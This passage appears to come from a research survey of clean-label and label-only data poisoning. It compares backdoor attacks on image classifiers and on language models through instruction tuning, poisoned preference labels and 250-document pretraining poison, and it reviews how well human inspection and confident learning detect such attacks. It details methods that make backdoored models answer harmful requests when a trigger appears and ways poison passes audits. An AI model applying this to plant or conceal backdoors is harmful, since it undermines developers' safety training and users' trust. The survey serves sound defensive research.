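Using released labels tests only whether those labels work in another laboratory. Dey and Islam also tested the whole procedure by generating labels for three other pairs of classes with the same method. The success rate was 99.4% for getting cars classified as trucks, 94.7% for dogs as cats and 94.4% for cats as dogs. A model trained on correct labels already classifies 6.1% of striped dogs as cats, so ordinary confusion accounts for a little of the dog-to-cat figure. The equivalent figure for trucks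 and deer is 0.1%.

Most of the flips relabelled trucks as deer, but some were on other objects or used other wrong classes, because the ranking covers the whole training set and accepts whichever wrong class the optimisation selects. Of the 1,500 false labels in the released set, 1,297 were on trucks and 1,209 were "deer". A reviewer who looked only for trucks labelled as deer would miss some of the false labels.

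Dey and Islam did not reproduce the corner-patch result. They measured 32.4% in a single run, against a published 99.9%, although clean accuracy was almost identical at 89.94% and 89.91%. They attribute the gap to having used a patch in one corner, while Jha and colleagues used one in each of the four. They treat the result as partial and draw no conclusions from it.

That explanation is plausible, because random cropping, a routine training step that trims the edges of pictures, would often remove part or all of a single patch. Jha and colleagues put patches in all four corners so that the trigger would survive cropping. The 32.4% is still useful for estimating the risk from a particular trigger. It is only slightly above what ordinary flipping would produce, so a small change to the trigger can apparently remove most of the effect of a label-only attack.

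### Labels from a corrupted teacher

Developers have had some reason to think that knowledge distillation, in which a teacher model labels a student's training data, protects the student from backdoors. Jha and colleagues trained a teacher with a conventional backdoor that worked 99.9% of the time, then used it to label clean pictures for a student. The backdoor worked on the student 0.20% of the time. A backdoored teacher behaves normally on pictures without the trigger, so its labels for clean pictures contain no information about the backdoor.

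An attacker can get around this by choosing the teacher's answers on purpose. Teachers usually return probabilities, so the attacker can use FLIP's soft labels without converting them into flips. Jha and colleagues call this version softFLIP. For each picture, they mixed the optimised soft label $q$ with the true label $y$:

$$\tilde{y} = \alpha\,y + (1-\alpha)\,q$$

A larger $\alpha$ brings the label closer to the correct one. With the stripes and ResNet-18, $\alpha = 0.8$ gave a success rate of 86.1% and clean accuracy of 93.67%, about 0.4 points below a model trained on correct labels. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the success rate was 95.6% and clean accuracy was 93.25%. Flipping 1,000 labels outright on the same network gave a success rate of 81.2% and clean accuracy of 92.73%, both lower than with either value of $\alpha$. With patches in the corners and ResNet-32, the attack succeeded every time,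 even at $\alpha = 0.9$.

Whenever $\alpha$ is above 0.5, the correct class has the highest probability for every picture, so a developer who compared the teacher's top answers with known labels would find no errors. However, the attacker may change the probabilities on every picture, so softFLIP has no equivalent of FLIP's 2% budget.

Jha and colleagues assume that the attacker can return any probabilities for the student's pictures. This assumption fits a hosted labelling service, which could look up the probabilities the attacker chose for each picture. An attacker who shares a teacher for download would have to train it to produce them.

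### Triggers that are already in the pictures

A label-only attacker has an easier task if the trigger occurs naturally in some of the training pictures. In *Clean-Image Backdoor*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023) found such triggers in multi-label data, where annotators list every object in a picture. The attacker picks a combination of objects, such as a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light, and falsifies the annotations of training pictures that contain all of them. When a new picture contains that combination, the trained model can miss an object that is present, report one that isn't, or mistake one object for another.

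Nobody has to alter a picture at any stage, but the attacker has less control. Rong, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks*, object that the attacker can't turn an arbitrary picture into a triggered one and must wait for a scene that contains the trigger. The method also doesn't work on data with one label per picture.

This attack is also fairly easy to notice. Xu and colleagues tested it on VOC 2007, a standard set of photographs with several objects each, by falsifying annotations on 5% of the pictures. The attack succeeded 87.5% of the time, but mean average precision, a measure of how well the model finds objects, was only 74.8% for the class under attack. With their own attack, which succeeded 67.5% of the time, it was 93.5%.

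Rong and colleagues adapted the idea to single-label data. Their attacker scores every training picture by a weighted sum of the pixels in one corner and gives the highest-scoring 5% the target label, whatever they show. At test time, the attacker can use a picture that already scores high or adjust the corner of another picture until it scores high too. On CIFAR-10 with a standard network, the attack succeeded on 89.9% of naturally high-scoring pictures and 48.2% of adjusted ones. When the attacker changed only 2% of labels, most of the adjusted pictures failed.

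Xu and colleagues explain that a natural trigger inherently causes errors on ordinary pictures. If 5% of training pictures have the feature, about 5% of ordinary test pictures will have it too, and the model will misclassify many of them even without an attacker present. At an attack success rate of 89.9%, these errors would affect roughly 4% of the test set. The attacker can reduce them only by choosing a rarer feature, which leaves fewer training pictures from which the model can learn the trigger.

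Xu and colleagues look for features that a model can learn from very few pictures. They train an image generator to produce two versions of any picture, one with a feature and one without it. The feature must occur in real training pictures, be easy for a network to detect, and be unrelated to the picture's class. In one example, the feature is the background colour. The attacker relabels the training pictures that show the feature most clearly, then uses the generator to add the feature to test pictures.

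This attack succeeded 92.1% of the time on average across six datasets with 0.5% of labels changed, and it lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points. The earlier attacks in the same comparison succeeded 50.9% of the time with 10% of labels changed, and they lowered clean accuracy by 8.6 points. When the attacker had access to only 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, the attack still succeeded 90.3% of the time.

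Much of the improvement comes from the choice of feature. When Xu and colleagues instead relabelled the darkest 1% of CIFAR-10 pictures, the attack succeeded 42.9% of the time, compared with 100% for the feature their method found.

The number of false labels an attacker needs also depends on the dataset. With 0.1% of labels changed, or 50 pictures, the attack succeeded 98.5% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 45.9% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. On CIFAR-100 the rate rose to 92.1% when 0.5% of labels were changed, which is good evidence that the false labels caused the attack's success. On CIFAR-10 the rate was nearly as high with 50 false labels as with 500, so those figures alone don't rule out that an unpoisoned model would also misclassify the generated pictures.

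### The cost of losing control of the inputs

The table compares how many poisoned CIFAR-10 examples a conventional dirty-label attacker and a more restricted attacker each need. All the numbers are for attacks on all classes other than the target.

| Attacker changes | Trigger | Poisoned examples | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures and labels (Zeng and colleagues) | Plain patch | 25 | 88.1% |
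| Labels only (Jha and colleagues) | Fixed stripes | 1,000 | 88.9% |
| Labels only (Rong and colleagues) | Pixel pattern in one corner | 2,500 | 48.2% |
| Labels only (Xu and colleagues) | Feature found by a generator | 50 | 98.5% |
| Pictures only (Yang and colleagues) | Checkerboard | 20 | 95.7% |

An attacker who must use a given trigger needed about 40 times as many examples when able to change only labels, 1,000 instead of 25. This ratio is rough because the triggers and networks differ. It also understates the disadvantage in one respect, since FLIP requires a reference model and most of the training pictures, while the attacker with 25 stamped pictures needs neither.

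Attacks that use stripes as the trigger allow a closer comparison between the two restricted attackers. The clean-label attacks described earlier, with 500 striped pictures, succeeded 92.5% of the time in one laboratory and 60.5% in another. Jha and colleagues measured a success rate of 58.1% with 500 false labels and no striped pictures. The laboratories used different networks and stripes of different strengths, so these results don't establish which attacker is stronger. They suggest that, with this trigger, losing control of the pictures weakens an attacker about as much as losing control of the labels.

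Being limited to changing only labels or only pictures hinders an attacker much less if the attacker can design the trigger. On CIFAR-10, 50 false labels or 20 altered pictures were enough, close to the 25 examples that the conventional attacker used with a plain patch. An attacker with full control and an equally good trigger might need even fewer.

A label-only attacker also does more damage to ordinary performance with each false label. A model can fit a conventional attacker's false labels by learning the trigger, but FLIP puts false labels on ordinary images of trucks, so the model also learns something false about trucks. Clean accuracy with FLIP fell by 0.7 points at 500 flips, 1.7 at 1,000 and 2.5 at 1,500, about the same as with random flips. A developer who knows what accuracy to expect might notice a loss of two points, but could easily attribute it to careless annotation.

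## Experiments on language models, where responses and preferences act as labels

Language models learn from several kinds of data, and only some of it has labels in the sense used for images. A photograph of a deer has one correct class, but a question asked of a chatbot may have many good answers, so an attacker who has to keep every label correct may still have many responses to choose from.

### What acts as the label

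In text classification, the label is a class, such as "positive" for a film review. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, uses pairs of a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) treats the response as the label. Training lowers the loss

$$-\sum_t \ln p_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is one token of the response (a word or part of a word) and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. Each token is a small classification problem, and whoever wrote the response set the correct answer.

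In preference data, an annotator sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. The label is the annotator's choice.

Pretraining comes first and uses far more text than the other stages, much of it from the public web. It applies the same loss to whole documents, so every token is the label for the text before it. Someone who writes a web page writes both the inputs and the labels, so a pretraining attacker always has label control over their own documents. An experiment can't remove that control without turning the attack into a different one.

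### Choosing hard texts in classification

Kirci and Gursoy raised the average success rate of their clean-label attacks from 42.2%, with randomly chosen texts, to 67.7% with their best selection method. This method ranks the target-class texts by the probability a surrogate model assigns to that class, then adds the trigger to the texts with the lowest probability. Two other methods, which picked texts close to the surrogate's decision threshold, averaged 55.2% and 53.1%.

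Almost all of the improvement was on pretrained models. The average rose from 36.8% to 69.8% across BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, but only from 58.1% to 61.3% for an older type of network trained from scratch. The surrogate model also has to resemble the victim model. With a fixed-sentence trigger on the long IMDB reviews, texts chosen using BERT gave a success rate of 90.3% against RoBERTa, while texts chosen using the older network gave 5.0%.

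The overall gain of 25 points is probably a little too high, because seven of the 48 comparisons are affected by the training runs that seem to have failed. Without these seven, the averages are 48.8% and 69.4%, a gain of about 21 points.

It is also unclear whether all the chosen texts had correct labels. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, searched for hard examples in a similar way and found many whose original labels were wrong, which they removed by hand. Kirci and Gursoy assume that every text labelled with the target class truly belongs to it. If some of their poisoned texts were mislabelled from the start, the attacker got dirty-label examples without changing any labels.

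### A matched comparison in instruction tuning

Wan and colleagues also ran one of the few direct comparisons of clean-label and dirty-label poisoning in instruction tuning. They fine-tuned T5 language models on about 500 examples from each of ten sentiment and toxicity datasets, and spread the poisoned examples across five of the datasets. The attacker wanted the model to judge any text containing a trigger name or phrase favourably, including in thirteen tasks not used in training.

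The dirty-label attacker took hostile texts that mentioned the phrase and labelled them positive. The clean-label attacker could use only texts that really were positive. To choose them, Wan and colleagues started from a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each phrase. If the trigger phrase appears $x_T$ times in a text, and the classifier gives the text a probability $p$ of being positive, the text pulls the phrase's weight upward with strength

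$$x_T\,(1-p)$$

This pull is the same as in the earlier two-feature model, multiplied by the number of times the phrase appears. The best clean-label examples therefore repeat the phrase and are positive in a way that a model fails to detect. In practice, many were only slightly positive.

| Poisoned examples | Success, false labels | Success, correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92.8% | 55.6% |
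| 200 | – | 71.6% |
| 400 | – | 77.6% |

The clean-label attacker with 400 examples still did worse than the dirty-label attacker with 100. The last 200 examples added only six points, so catching up might have taken far more than 400. But with equal numbers of examples, the gap is much smaller than for plain triggers on CIFAR-10, where correct labels left the attack almost useless. One reason may be that both attackers here chose their examples with the same kind of search. Another may be that a name occurs naturally in opinions about it, so the model may learn to associate it with the label more easily than it would a patch added to a picture of a deer.

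Model size mattered too. The clean-label attack succeeded only 24.8% of the time on the smallest model, which had 770 million parameters.

These tasks still had classes as answers, but Wan and colleagues also attacked tasks with free-form answers, such as translation and summarisation, by replacing the correct output with a random word or the trigger phrase. These replacements are plainly wrong, and there was no clean-label version of the attack for comparison.

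### Responses that look harmless

For free-form answers, *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* calls poisoned responses "clean-label" if they are meaningful and grammatical enough to pass a manual check. The attacker might want a model to slip advertising into its answers or to refuse reasonable requests. This definition restricts the attacker less than the one used in image classification, because the attacker still decides what the response says.

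Later attacks use harmless responses to make a model answer harmful requests. *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on LLMs* (2025) points out that poison with openly harmful answers can damage a model's safety training in general, which makes the attack easy to notice. The paper's attack uses only harmless questions and answers, and every answer begins with a similar expression of willingness to help. The model learns to begin this way when it sees the trigger. When a harmful request contains the trigger at test time, the model begins the same way and goes on to answer the request.

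In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) used a single word of agreement as the entire poisoned response. They added a trigger word to unsafe requests and paired each request with the one-word agreement. They also included an equal number of other unsafe requests paired with refusals. The training sets had between 1,000 and 10,000 examples. Above about 50 poisoned examples, the models gave the one-word agreement almost every time the trigger was present. Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters often went on to write a harmful answer, and the attack success rate reached about 80%. GPT-3.5 usually produced only the word of agreement.

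The fine-tuned models gave some harmful answers without the trigger, but on average gave them about five times as often with it. Another language model, GPT-4o, scored each answer as safe or unsafe, so the success rate depends on its judgement.

Tan and colleagues call this "benign-label" poisoning and sensibly distinguish it from clean-label poisoning. The word is harmless by itself, but the correct response to an unsafe request is a refusal, so the request and response together are a dirty-label example. A reviewer who read both could see the problem, but a filter that checked only the responses would miss it.

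Whether the pair is correct also seems to affect how well the attack works. According to Tan and colleagues, Kong and others had earlier paired the same one-word agreement with harmless questions, where it is an acceptable if unhelpful reply, and succeeded only about 10% of the time. Kong and others then got strong results by optimising the trigger and adding to the response. The two groups didn't use matched budgets, so the gap between 10% and 80% doesn't show how much less effective the attack becomes when responses must be acceptable. The same pattern appeared with images, where plain clean-label attacks did badly and optimised ones did well.

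### Correct answers with a misleading score beside them

An input field can come to control a model's answers even when every training response is correct and nobody is attacking the model. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) fine-tuned three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. Each option had a score next to it, and the correct option always had the high score. At test time, they moved the high score to a wrong option.

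The models chose that wrong option 97% to 100% of the time on a set of common-sense questions. Models trained without scores chose it 12% to 16% of the time in the main comparison. When Jia and Wu removed the scores, the models still averaged 72% to 78% accuracy, so an ordinary test would give little sign of the problem. Training with a nonsense word in place of "reward" worked just as well.

The score has to be reliable during training for this to happen. On a set of science questions, a model trained with a score that was right half the time followed a misleading score on 5.3% of questions, compared with 94.6% for a model trained with a perfectly reliable score.

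An attacker who could edit the scores but not the answers would be a clean-label attacker, and would succeed easily because of where the cue is placed. A patch stamped on a few images of deer adds no useful information to what is already in the images, but a score that marks the right option in every question lets the model answer without using the question. In the main experiments, the score appeared in all the training data, up to 8,000 questions. Jia and Wu also found that misleading scores reduced accuracy somewhat when only 1% to 10% of the examples had scores, so a dataset with a smaller annotated part is worth checking too.

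### Preferences and the share an attacker must control

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies a malicious annotator in reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, developers first train a reward model to predict which response people prefer, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The annotator writes unsafe prompts that contain a trigger and labels the more harmful response as the better one. The annotator wants the trained model to answer any unsafe request that contains the trigger.

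The annotator controls the prompt and the choice but doesn't write the responses. For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, let $r(x,y)$ be the reward. Training lowers

$$-\ln\sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})-r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

where $\sigma$ converts the difference into a probability. Only the difference matters, which makes the choice of label unusually important. Suppose the reward depends on safety, with $s=1$ for a safe response and $s=-1$ for a harmful one, and on whether the trigger is present, with $t=1$ or $0$:

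$$r = a\,s + b\,t + c\,s\,t$$

The safe response then scores higher by $2(a+ct)$. The term $b\,t$ cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. The backdoor works only if $c$ is below $-a$. False choices lower $c$ and honest ones raise it, so in this simple model an annotator who chooses honestly can't plant the backdoor with any number of triggered prompts, and would make it less likely.

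Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack on about 42,500 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset. The table shows how often the reward model still preferred the safe response in test pairs with the trigger.

| Poisoned share of comparisons | 7-billion-parameter reward model | 13-billion-parameter reward model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 42.3% | 42.0% |
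| 3% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

About 212 false choices were enough to make both reward models favour the harmful response more often than not. Accuracy on pairs without the trigger hardly changed. Reversing every choice of a model that is right 73% of the time would leave it right 27% of the time, and the lowest figures are close to that. This explains why going from 5% to 10% had so little effect.

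The final language model was harder to corrupt. The backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the comparisons (roughly 2,100) were false, ten times as many as it took to mislead the reward model. Poisoning 3% was enough if the attacker wanted harmful answers on only one topic. It also worked, though less strongly, if the developer trained on the prompts twice. Models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters became vulnerable at about the same poisoning rate.

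The 5% figure depends on the developer reusing the poisoned prompts in the second stage and not checking for malicious choices, both of which favour the attacker. Rando and Tramèr also tested only one dataset size, so their results don't show whether an attacker would need to poison 5% of a dataset ten times as large or still about 2,100 comparisons.

In the 2023 experiments, supervised fine-tuning on the poisoned data, without the reinforcement stage, did not produce a backdoor that worked on unseen prompts. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted such a backdoor with supervised fine-tuning alone, using harmful answers to triggered requests. The results may differ because their starting model had already learned to follow instructions and refuse unsafe ones, while the 2023 experiments started from models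 that had only been pretrained.

There is less evidence on direct preference optimisation, a newer method that trains the language model on chosen and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark by Fu and others in which poisoning attacks on this method were feasible. Jia and Wu used the method to train on their multiple-choice questions, where the chosen answer was always correct and always had the high score. In the two settings that gave a usable result, a misleading score made a wrong option the model's top choice on 80.9% and 61.9% of questions, compared with 6.0% and 14.0% without scores. They based these figures on the model's own scores for the option letters and didn't measure finished answers.

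Their cue avoids the cancellation in the reward formula because it points to one specific option. A clean-label attack on preference data may therefore be possible if the attacker can mark the responses as well as the prompt.

### Pretraining: 250 documents

The study by Souly and colleagues was a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. For its main experiments, the researchers pretrained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. In the main comparison, the 13-billion-parameter models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones, because larger models normally train on more text.

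The researchers tested whether a trigger could make a poisoned model switch to gibberish. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of 50 as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 for every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed.

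For the smallest model, 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens, and for the largest they were 0.00016%, so the percentage needed fell by a factor of about 20 while the count stayed the same. Anyone who assumes that an attacker must control a fixed share of a dataset will underestimate the risk to large models.

Souly and colleagues found the same dependence on the number of poisoned examples in two other tests. In the first, they resumed pretraining an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The second was the fine-tuning attack on safety training, where success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Tan and colleagues' threshold of about 50 is consistent with this, but they tested a much narrower range of dataset sizes.

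These results apply to attackers who wrote both the trigger and the text that follows it, so they don't establish whether a clean-label attacker would also need only a constant number of examples. Anthropic describes the behaviours in the study as simple and low-stakes, and leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or for attacks such as inserting flaws into code. The researchers also didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later stages that turn a model into a chatbot. They did find that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

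Anyone who reads a poisoned document can easily spot gibberish, but pretraining poison doesn't have to show the behaviour it teaches. Bouaziz and others (2025), cited by Souly and colleagues, optimised training text so that a model learned responses to particular prompts, even though neither the prompts nor the responses appeared in the data. This is similar to a hidden-trigger attack on images.

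### When more than one answer is correct

For generated text, it helps to replace the single correct label with a set $A(x)$ of acceptable responses to the prompt $x$. A reviewer can check whether a response $y$ belongs to $A(x)$. In classification, the set usually has one member, so an attacker restricted to it cannot choose the label. In instruction tuning, it may have thousands, so the attacker can still choose acceptable responses that share a wording or tone, or that promote the same product.

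A reviewer who accepts a response is therefore providing less protection than an independent person who writes a new one. For classes, these two checks nearly always agree. For generated text they often don't:

| Poisoned example | Would a careful reviewer accept it? | Would an independent annotator produce the same label? |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly positive review, labelled positive | Yes | Usually |
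| Helpful answer that mentions a product | Perhaps | Almost never |
| Harmless question, answer with a set opening | Yes | Seldom with the same opening |
| Unsafe request, one word of agreement | No | No |
| Multiple-choice question, correct option with a high score | Yes | Yes |

Wan and colleagues use the stricter standard when they argue that their clean-label examples would still work if the developer replaced the attacker's labels. Replacing the labels would remove the product mention and the set opening, so an attacker who relies on them has label control, even though a reviewer might find nothing to correct. Papers that call such attacks clean-label measure how well poison passes inspection, and their success rates don't show how well an attacker who can't choose the response would do.

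The set $A(x)$ can be a matter of opinion. People disagree about whether a chatbot should answer a borderline medical or legal question, so neither an answer nor a refusal is clearly a false label. Preference data has this problem throughout, since either choice is defensible if two responses are about equally good. Even without poison, the smaller reward model agreed with the recorded choice only 73% of the time. Rando and Tramèr regard this as a strong result for this dataset and note that human annotators agree with one another fairly seldom.

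An attacker could falsify only comparisons between responses that are close in harmfulness, and a second annotator would have no firm basis for objecting. However, these false choices would also do the least to train the reward model to prefer harmful responses. Rando and Tramèr poisoned random comparisons, comparisons on one topic, and those with the largest difference in harmfulness, but didn't test poisoning only the close ones.

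## What human inspection and dataset audits find

Restricting an attacker to correct labels matters only if the people who check data notice wrong labels and let altered pictures through when the labels are right. Researchers often state both assumptions without testing them. Turner and colleagues motivated their attack by arguing that mislabelled pictures would make a human reviewer suspicious. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), who poisoned the preference data behind image generators in *The Alignment Illusion*, likewise argue that dirty-label attacks are unlikely to survive audits and filters. Tests with outside reviewers mostly support the first assumption. Whether the second holds depends on the attack and on what the reviewers are told to look for.

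### Forty-eight professional labellers

Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) ran the most direct test, in *Meta-Sift*. They made 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and poisoned 10% of each set with a different attack. They recruited 48 people from three data-labelling companies to inspect one set each, so three people checked every attack. The reviewers saw each picture with its label and decided whether the picture was clean and fitted the label.

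| What the attacker changed | Attacks tested | Poisoned pictures that reviewers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 1 | 8.3% |
| Pictures and labels | 10 | 10.8% |
| Pictures only | 5 | More than 86% |

Someone who flagged a tenth of the pictures at random would miss 90% of the poison, so the professionals did only slightly better than chance on clean-label attacks. The label-only figure is the least certain of the three figures because it covers one attack and three reviewers. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and Zeng and colleagues note that larger ones might give different results.

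The reviewers also flagged 9.13% of the clean pictures. That error rate is tolerable when a tenth of the set is poisoned, but real attacks can poison a much smaller share. If the same reviewers checked all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures for 75 stamped and mislabelled ones, they would catch about 67 and wrongly flag about 4,560 clean ones. Only 1.4% of the flagged pictures would be poisoned, and someone would have to check the flagged pictures again to find them.

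The few poisoned pictures that reviewers miss can also do harm if the developer uses the inspected pictures as a trusted reference set for other defences. In one test by Zeng and colleagues, a detector caught 99.95% of poisoned pictures when its 100 reference pictures were all clean, but only 3.11% when one of them was poisoned.

### People who judged only the picture

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Hide and Seek*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about altered inputs. They collected 30,369 judgements in 1,526 responses from computer-science students at three institutions. The pictures came from six datasets and 20 attacks, half of which fool a finished model without changing its training data. Participants said whether a picture looked different from its original or, when they had no original, whether it looked suspicious, but they didn't check labels.

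| What participants could compare the picture with | Altered pictures noticed | Unaltered pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The original | 75.9% | 5.2% |
| Three other pictures from the same dataset | 62.2% | 12.5% |
| Nothing | 67.9% | 23.7% |

Without reference pictures, participants noticed about 6 percentage points more of the altered pictures but also flagged 11 points more of the unaltered ones. They seem to have become more suspicious of all the pictures, and no better at telling the two kinds apart. Liu and colleagues take the last row as evidence against the common claim that people who don't know a dataset are easier to fool, but the increase in false alarms suggests the opposite.

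Of the 20 attacks, only the hidden-trigger attack and one that adds a gradual change in brightness were clean-label. Liu and colleagues call clean-label poison "highly detectable". On average, participants noticed backdoor attacks that spread faint noise over the whole picture, such as the hidden-trigger attack, 70% to 80% of the time. In the *Meta-Sift* test, reviewers caught less than 14% of clean-label poison.

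The two studies used different clean-label attacks, and two attacks are a small basis for generalising. The tasks also differed. Zeng and colleagues' labellers worked through 1,000 pictures, a tenth of them altered. Liu and colleagues' students saw 20 at a time, with the smallest pictures enlarged, and in the side-by-side test nine out of ten were altered. People probably look harder for tampering when they keep finding it. Zeng and colleagues' task is closer to ordinary labelling, while Liu and colleagues' side-by-side test is closer to an audit by someone who already suspects an attack.

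A picture can also look altered while its label is still right, as when a grainy photo of a deer is labelled "deer". The plain clean-label attack puts a visible patch on correctly labelled pictures, and participants noticed patches about 90% of the time. A reviewer told only to check labels would pass a correctly labelled deer with a patch on it, but one also told to look for odd marks would usually catch it, and adding that instruction takes almost no effort.

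Human inspection would work better on some datasets than on others. Without reference pictures, participants flagged 48.8% of the unaltered pictures in MNIST-M, a set of digits on coloured backgrounds, but under 5.5% in ImageNet, where the photographs are larger. Small patches were harder to notice in ImageNet, though.

Liu and colleagues first planned to use Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, but gave up on it because the answers were close to random. They had paid $0.50 for each of 200 questionnaires and accepted only workers with approval rates above 95%. Workers still called pairs "different" about half the time, whether the two pictures were identical or had nothing in common.

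### Tests run by the designers of attacks

Some researchers have asked other people to look for the poisoned data the researchers made. The table gives results for five attacks. *WaNet* (2021) bends pictures slightly, *Megatron* (2024) is a clean-label attack on vision transformers, *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) hides logos in training pictures for image generators, and *SteganoBackdoor* (2025) poisons text. Xiang and colleagues add their trigger while a generator produces the picture.

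| Attack | Judges | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WaNet* | 40 people trained on the attack | Say whether each of 50 traffic-sign pictures is genuine (half were altered) | Took 38.6% of altered pictures for genuine |
| *Megatron* | Volunteers | Pick the poisoned picture from a pair | For about half the pairs, right less than 48% of the time |
| *Silent Branding Attack* | Study participants | Judge 25 poisoned and 25 original pictures for use in training | Seldom noticed the hidden logos, easily noticed crudely pasted ones |
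| *SteganoBackdoor* | Six PhD students who had read the paper | Find any poison in 100 sentences (one was poisoned) | Two found it |
| Xiang and colleagues | 20 people briefed on typical triggers | Pick the poisoned picture from five, in 200 groups per dataset | No better than chance |

Attack designers have an interest in low detection rates, so these results need some care. The *Megatron* figure covers only the half of the pairs that were hardest to tell apart. *SteganoBackdoor* draws no conclusions from its test of six students. The students also couldn't see the labels, so the test can't show whether a mismatch between sentence and label would have revealed the poison.

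*WaNet* is a dirty-label attack, so its study measures only how visible the alteration is. The judges in that study had been taught how the attack works, and they caught 61.4% of the altered pictures. Liu and colleagues tested the same attack on people who hadn't been taught this, and those people noticed between 17.8% and 32.6%. The pictures and tasks differed, but training reviewers on a known attack may well double what they catch.

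### Clean-label attacks that don't look clean

Asking people whether a sample looks suspicious tests a claim about its label only indirectly. *VenoMave* (2020), which presents an attack on speech recognition, reports a more direct test in which listeners supplied their own labels by transcribing the poisoned recordings, on average about 40 each, without being told which ones had been altered. Based on the results, the paper concedes that some of its poison didn't count as clean-label. It adds that nobody had done such a study for any clean-label attack on images.

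In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues (2020) rebuilt four attacks that their designers had called clean-label. They judged examples themselves, without a panel, and reported that the attacks often produced obvious distortions. The paper shows two examples, a picture labelled "cat" in which the cat is unrecognisable and an extremely noisy picture of an airplane. Only the first clearly breaks the clean-label condition, because the airplane may still be recognisable.

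They then repeated each attack, but allowed no colour value in a picture to change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Attack | Aim | Success, original settings | Success, with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | One chosen test picture | 92% | 7% |
| Convex polytope | One chosen test picture | 88% | 80% |
| Label-consistent | Backdoor | 86% | 10% |
| Hidden-trigger | Backdoor | 69% | 59% |

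Feature collision is the 2018 attack by Shafahi and colleagues, and the convex polytope attack surrounds the chosen picture with several poisoned ones in the network's internal feature space. Each figure comes from 100 trials. Feature collision and the label-consistent attack clearly lost most of their success under the limit, so that success had depended on large distortions. The success rates of the other two attacks fell by 8 and 10 points, which chance alone could explain.

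The first version of the benchmark nevertheless said that the limit significantly weakened every attack. The conference version, *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021), says only that the limit weakened them. It also corrects the limit listed for the original hidden-trigger attack from 8 to 16, which removes a contradiction with the table.

Schwarzschild and colleagues included the limit of 8 in a standard test. The attacker alters 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, and the victim trains a network from scratch with the usual random crops and flips. The label-consistent attack succeeded 1.00% of the time and the hidden-trigger attack 2.67%. The best of the six attacks, a targeted one called Witches' Brew, succeeded 26% of the time. Poison that looked clean was mostly weak in 2020, but that is no longer safe to assume, because the checkerboard that Yang and colleagues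 published in 2026 worked with 20 faintly altered pictures.

The limit doesn't guarantee that people will overlook the poison, either. Liu and colleagues concluded that a change of 8 spread over a whole picture is still strong enough to notice. The deer probably stays recognisable, though, so the label would pass a check even if the picture looks grainy.

### How confident learning finds wrong labels

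Reviewers catch most wrong labels, but a wrong label may not be an attack. How suspicious it is depends on how many accidental errors the dataset contains. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a way to estimate that number without knowing any true labels.

It starts with cross-validation. The developer splits the data into parts, trains a model on all but one of them, and uses it to predict the labels in the part left out. Repeating this for each part gives every example a set of class probabilities from a model that never saw its label. Write $\hat p(j;x)$ for the probability of class $j$ given to example $x$, and $n_j$ for the number of examples labelled $j$. Each class then gets a threshold, the average confidence in examples that carry its label:

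$$t_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{x\text{ labelled }j}\hat p(j;x)$$

An example labelled $i$ counts as truly $j$ if the model's probability for $j$ reaches the threshold $t_j$. If it reaches the thresholds for several classes, it counts as the most probable of them. For example, if the threshold for trucks is 0.8 and the model gives a picture labelled "deer" a 0.85 probability of being a truck, the picture goes into the cell "labelled deer, truly truck". The thresholds differ by class because models are more confident about some classes than others.

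Let $C_{ij}$ be the number of examples in each cell. Examples that reach no threshold are in none of them, so the method scales each row up to the number of labels actually given:

$$\hat Q_{ij} = \frac{n_i}{n}\cdot\frac{C_{ij}}{\sum_k C_{ik}}$$

The method estimates the joint distribution of given and true labels. If 5,000 pictures are labelled "deer", and the method counts 4,000 true deer and 40 trucks among them, it scales those counts to total 5,000 and estimates about 50 mislabelled trucks. Adding up all the cells where the two labels differ gives the estimated error rate for the whole dataset. The method then flags that share of the examples, starting with those whose given label has a predicted probability furthest below that of the best alternative.

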